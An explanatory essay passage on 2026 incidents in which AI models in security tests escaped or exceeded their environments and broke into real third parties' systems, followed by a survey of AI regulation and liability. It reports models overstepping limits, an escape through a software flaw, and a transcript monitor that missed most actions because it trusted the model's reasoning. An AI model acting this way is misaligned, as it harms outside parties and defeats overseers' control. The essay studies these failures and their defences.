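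False descriptions also occur outside security tests. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database was reportedly working on a test system, and any owner might tell an assistant "this is only the test account" when it isn't. Anthropic thinks behaviour like that in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. But in simulated software jobs outside security, when Mythos 5 couldn't finish the task within the limits of its environment, it tried to get past them in 59% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

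### The missing boundary

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar treats the incidents as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta that "misconfigurations" are unacceptable when the stakes are this high. Anthropic agrees that the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation offers more certainty than any improvement to the prompt or the model could, because a model with no route to a company's computers can't attack them, whether or not it identifies them as real.

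But this certainty depends on someone having set up the isolation correctly. The people relying on it could not see the wrong setting, and the prompt they gave the model contained the same mistake. CaMeL and the other designs that restrict an agent's tools also depend on correct setup, because they work only if every action passes through the software. Isolation can also fail when everyone has configured it as intended. In the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and went on to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

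Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the kind of design that the FAA's rule about single failures is meant to exclude. It now requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise can be solved. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope. Anthropic has built its own monitor, which blocks an escape before it happens and alerts a person. The company reports that this monitor reliably catches behaviour like that in the incidents.

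An older monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which treated everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A second layer of protection can therefore fail for the same reason as the first if it relies on the first layer's reasoning. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic tested, but testers turn them off because they would also block the exercises.

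### What training contributed

Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise suggests that the break-ins depended on the model as well as the containment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be otherwise. The two newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake.

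Anthropic identifies one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left those tasks out of the other version's training and penalised it for asking needless questions. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse results on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. Users got a more persistent assistant, but the same persistence kept Mythos 5 looking through more than 1,000 actions for a way to publish its software.

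Better training has so far improved models' judgement in some situations but not others. When the researchers replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue every time. It almost never declined when they replayed the moment at which the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. The internal model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, seems to have been partly luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

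The containment failure therefore put strangers at risk, and the models' training explains much of why the attacks went so far. Isolation matters more for a guarantee, because correct isolation would have prevented all four incidents, while better judgement would only have made them less likely. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although its second account was harsher than its first. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

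### Whether a formal command language would have helped

Somebody could have made the same mistake as Anthropic's sentence by writing `internet_access = false` in a settings file, and a program that relied on the file would have used false information too. Exact commands might even have directed an attack at the wrong victim. In OpenAI's case, the fictional target's name matched a real website's domain, so an exact command to attack that domain would have reached the real site once the connection was open.

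It matters more whether a line of text controls the network or only describes it. A firewall rule against outgoing traffic blocks it as long as the firewall is running and all the traffic passes through it, whereas the sentence in the prompt had no effect on the network. Formal rules do have an advantage here, because software can enforce and test them. Before each run, a short program could try to reach an outside address and cancel the exercise if it succeeded. A fixed list of numerical addresses, enforced outside the model, would also have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company with the similar name.

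A conventional scanning program that worked through such a list would never have looked for another company, opened an email account or tried to find money for a phone number. It would also have been useless for the test, because the developers wanted to know what a general-purpose model would come up with.

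## What the law asks for: from proposed red lines to the rules in force

Three years before those tests, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the US Senate to forbid AI systems from breaking into other computers. His written testimony of 25 July, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), proposed basic safety requirements for every AI system on the market. If a system violated one, its provider would have to withdraw it immediately and might also pay a fine. Many people now call such requirements red lines.

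### Russell's red lines

Russell's examples of unacceptable behaviour are an AI system copying itself, breaking into other computer systems, giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real people. He suggests that another rule might forbid systems from revealing secrets accidentally included in their training data. Providers would also need a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate.

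He puts the burden of proof on the provider. Makers of aircraft, medicines and sandwiches have to show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. His answer to the objection that developers may be unable to show this is "If that's not possible, so be it." He expects the rules to push developers to research how to make their systems predictable. But he concedes that a system could meet all the requirements and still do harm, and that nobody yet knows enough to prescribe a safe design for AI, as regulators can for a standard nuclear reactor.

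The proposal combines two rules that need different evidence. Withdrawing a system after a violation requires only that somebody notice the violation, while approving one before sale requires a standard of proof. Russell's comparisons suggest a standard weaker than a strict guarantee. Regulators approve medicines with known side effects, the FAA tolerates a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours, and an inspector who passes a sandwich shop doesn't promise that nobody will fall ill.

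The withdrawal rule is much stricter if a single violation triggers it. A model that writes a billion replies a day and defames somebody in one reply per billion, on average, would have about a 63% chance of triggering the rule on its first day.

In 2026, models from four developers would also have violated the rule against breaking into computers, if it were taken literally. A regulator would have had to decide whether a break-in counts when it happens during a test with the usual filters off. The threat of withdrawal might have made the developers check beforehand that their test environments were sealed. It might also have discouraged Anthropic from searching its old test runs for break-ins, so a rule that punishes every violation a company finds needs a second rule requiring the company to search for violations.

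### The case against demanding certainty

In *It Is Impossible to Human-Proof AI Models*, written for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, McGarry (2024) argues that AI produces objectionable content mainly because people want it. He supports basic safeguards against fraud and faked pornography, but writes that a model controlled tightly enough to prevent every objectionable output "will inevitably squash useful and innovative speech". This is close to the sceptics' claim that a strict guarantee is incompatible with generality. Unlike Russell, McGarry would give up the guarantee to keep the generality.

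McGarry's main example is an engineer's complaint that a Microsoft image generator would draw teenagers with assault rifles, which is far less serious than giving instructions for a nerve agent. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2024 argument also covers more serious harm. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so Ng thinks lawmakers should regulate particular applications rather than the general technology. A motor maker who had to guarantee that no customer would build a bomb could comply only by not selling motors.

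Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to prevent harm. Someone who wants to steal passwords can ask a model for an ordinary marketing email and add the malicious link afterwards. To guarantee that a model never helped such a person, its developer would have to stop it from writing marketing emails at all.

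These arguments are stronger against some of Russell's red lines than others. Few customers need a model that can copy itself onto strangers' computers. A model that could never defame anybody would have to avoid most statements about living people, because it can't always tell which are false, and so would be of little use for summarising the news. A ban on helping with chemical weapons falls in between, because a filter has to block some legitimate chemistry. A legislature could therefore accept Russell's principle for behaviours that are easy to define and can be ruled out with little loss of usefulness, and set a tolerable failure rate for the rest.

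### What the rules demand in December 2026

None of the main rules now in force or agreed demands a strict guarantee that a general-purpose system will do no harm.

| Rule | Operative words | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15, on high-risk systems | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | A tolerable risk, with some disclosure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
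| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | A process | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | risks "determined to be acceptable" | A tolerable risk, which the company defines | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | "clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | Disclosure | Applies since January 2026 |
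| White House accord | "robust internal controls" | A process, with audits | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act bases its heaviest duties on a system's intended purpose. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit, and controlling safety functions in products such as medical devices. *Article 15* requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must also declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's page on the article. The article on risk management requires providers to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", which implies that some risk will remain. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate mitigation, with stricter controls for more serious risks.

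Companies don't yet have to comply with Article 15, because the EU postponed it in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to finish its work, and that companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. How strict Article 15 is will therefore depend largely on how the standards define "appropriate". They could set a maximum success rate for prompt injection, for example, or merely require the provider to test for it.

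According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the EU postponed only certain duties. The AI Act's bans already apply, and the Omnibus adds to them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. These bans resemble red lines, but most forbid companies to build or use AI for specific purposes, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A developer doesn't have to prove that nobody could get its model to help with such a purpose.

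General-purpose models have many uses, so the Act regulates the most capable ones separately. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

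The stricter rules for high-risk uses fall on whoever chooses such a use. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. This division of responsibility is sensible when a firm sets up a product once and sells it. It will be harder to apply to an agent like OpenAI's dots, whose owner can have it order lunch and later rank job applicants without telling anyone.

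### The Code of Practice and its test of acceptable risk

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

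For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do. A tier might begin where a model could help a novice make a known chemical weapon. The company decides in advance which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards. It then adds a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and its safeguards may work less well than it thinks. The company may go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

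The Code's last step resembles Russell's proposal in putting the burden of justification on the company, but it also lets the company set the limit. Two developers could set different limits for the same danger and both comply, if they gave the Commission's AI Office a good enough justification. A company that sells the model has an obvious interest in finding the risk acceptable. However, a regulator who set one limit for every model would probably know less about the models than their developers do, and the limit might be out of date within a year.

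California relies more on publicity. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and lets the state fine them if they don't. It does not set the level of risk that the framework must achieve. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. Google's break-ins of May 2026 would probably not have qualified. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the way California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

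### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of the most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

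One phrase in the first layer sounds like a strict guarantee. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the controls are to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is almost the same as one of Russell's red lines, and firmer than the voluntary commitments of 2023, in which, as Russell complained, companies promised only to "give significant attention" to unacceptable behaviour.

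The rest of the accord is about process. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which they could be even if a model sometimes got past them. There is no penalty if a model does get past them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the signatories announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

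The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same day, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

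Audits could still do some good. For example, an auditor who tried to reach the internet from inside one of the 2026 test environments would have found the open connection in minutes. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. One of them is presumably what happens when an auditor reports a failure and the company releases the model anyway.

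### Paying for harm instead of preventing it

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harms of AI would take "robust legal liability", as well as regulation and an end to the race between developers. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to list every harm in advance or prove that a system will never cause one.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how this works for a chatbot's statements. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal,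 which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

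No restriction on the chatbot's tools would have helped Moffatt, because the harm came from a false statement that he reasonably believed. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal required reasonable care to make sure that the information was accurate and not misleading, rather than perfect accuracy. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company with good evidence of careful testing might win a similar case.

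The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a chatbot misleads 20 customers a month, who lose $650 each, or $13,000 in all. A company that could prevent this for $2,000 a month should do so. If prevention would cost $50,000, the formula excuses the company, and the 20 customers bear their own losses. Negligence law therefore tolerates some risk, much as the AI Act does. The alternative, strict liability, would make the company pay however careful it had been. That would guarantee the customers compensation, if the company could afford it, but not accurate answers.

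Liability works best when the victim knows who caused the loss and the loss is small enough for the company to pay. A firm whose data leaked through an assistant may never find out. No damages award could make up for an attack with a chemical weapon, and the damages might exceed everything the developer owns. Small losses may go unclaimed, since few people would go to a tribunal over C$650.

Developers nevertheless take the risk seriously. In its share prospectus, cited by Duball, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence, which is Moffatt's argument applied to an AI's actions.

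### The 2026 inquiry and the suit to stop development

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The commission is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Neither company has yet faced a formal charge.

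The FTC is applying its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices to AI. That power doesn't require AI to be harmless. A company deceives customers if it misleads them about something important to their decisions, such as how well its safeguards work. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A developer that admits some attacks will succeed, as OpenAI has done, is therefore safer from a charge of deception than one that promises security. It could still face a charge of unfairness if its customers had no practical way to protect themselves.

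A lawsuit filed on 12 November goes much further. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block continued development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The case is only a few weeks old, and the court has not ruled on the merits.

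Of all these legal efforts, this suit comes closest to Russell's "so be it". If it succeeded, a court would halt the work because the developers couldn't show it was safe enough. The leaders' warnings that the technology could be catastrophic are awkward for the defendants, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, or that stopping five American companies would prevent it.

### Sorting uses by the risk they can tolerate

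Cybersecurity authorities have suggested a test that an organisation can apply without waiting for a court. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes it from David C's analysis for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre: if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The test concerns attacks, but it also works for ordinary mistakes, as three uses with different stakes show.

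Suppose an assistant reads public newsletters and shows its owner a digest, but has no access to her private files and can't send anything. A prompt injection or a mistake can give her a false summary, which might waste her time or mislead her about the news. She can tolerate that as long as she checks the original before acting on anything important, so almost any current model would do.

Suppose a shop lets an assistant pay refunds of up to $200. It receives 100 fraudulent requests a month, each for $200, and the assistant approves 3% of them. The shop loses $600 a month, which may be less than it would pay a clerk to read every email. But if somebody finds a wording that always works, the same 100 requests will lose the shop $20,000, and more requests will follow. The shop can accept this risk if its payment software stops all automatic refunds once they reach, say, $5,000 in a month.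 The largest possible loss then doesn't depend on the model, though some honest customers will have to wait for a human.

Suppose an assistant reads patients' notes and sets the dose on a hospital infusion pump, and gets one dose in 100,000 dangerously wrong. Over a million doses, about ten patients would be in danger. A fixed maximum in the pump's own software would prevent the largest overdoses, but the right dose for one patient can kill another, and so can too little of a drug. The remaining risk is intolerable, so the model shouldn't control the pump. It could still draft a note for a pharmacist, provided that the pharmacist works out the dose independently instead of just clicking "approve".

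The test does not specify who decides what is tolerable. The shop bears most of its own losses, but the hospital's patients would bear the risk of a decision that saved the hospital money. Russell made this objection in 2023 to OpenAI's advice to avoid high-stakes uses, saying that it puts the burden on users, many of whom may have little interest in preventing risks to others. This is a reason for the law to set the limit in a hospital, even if a shop can set its own.

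This sorting is harder to maintain with a general-purpose assistant, because the same one could do all three jobs. A nurse who uses it for newsletters might also ask it to adjust a pump. If the hospital never connects the assistant to the pumps, that request will fail whatever she types.
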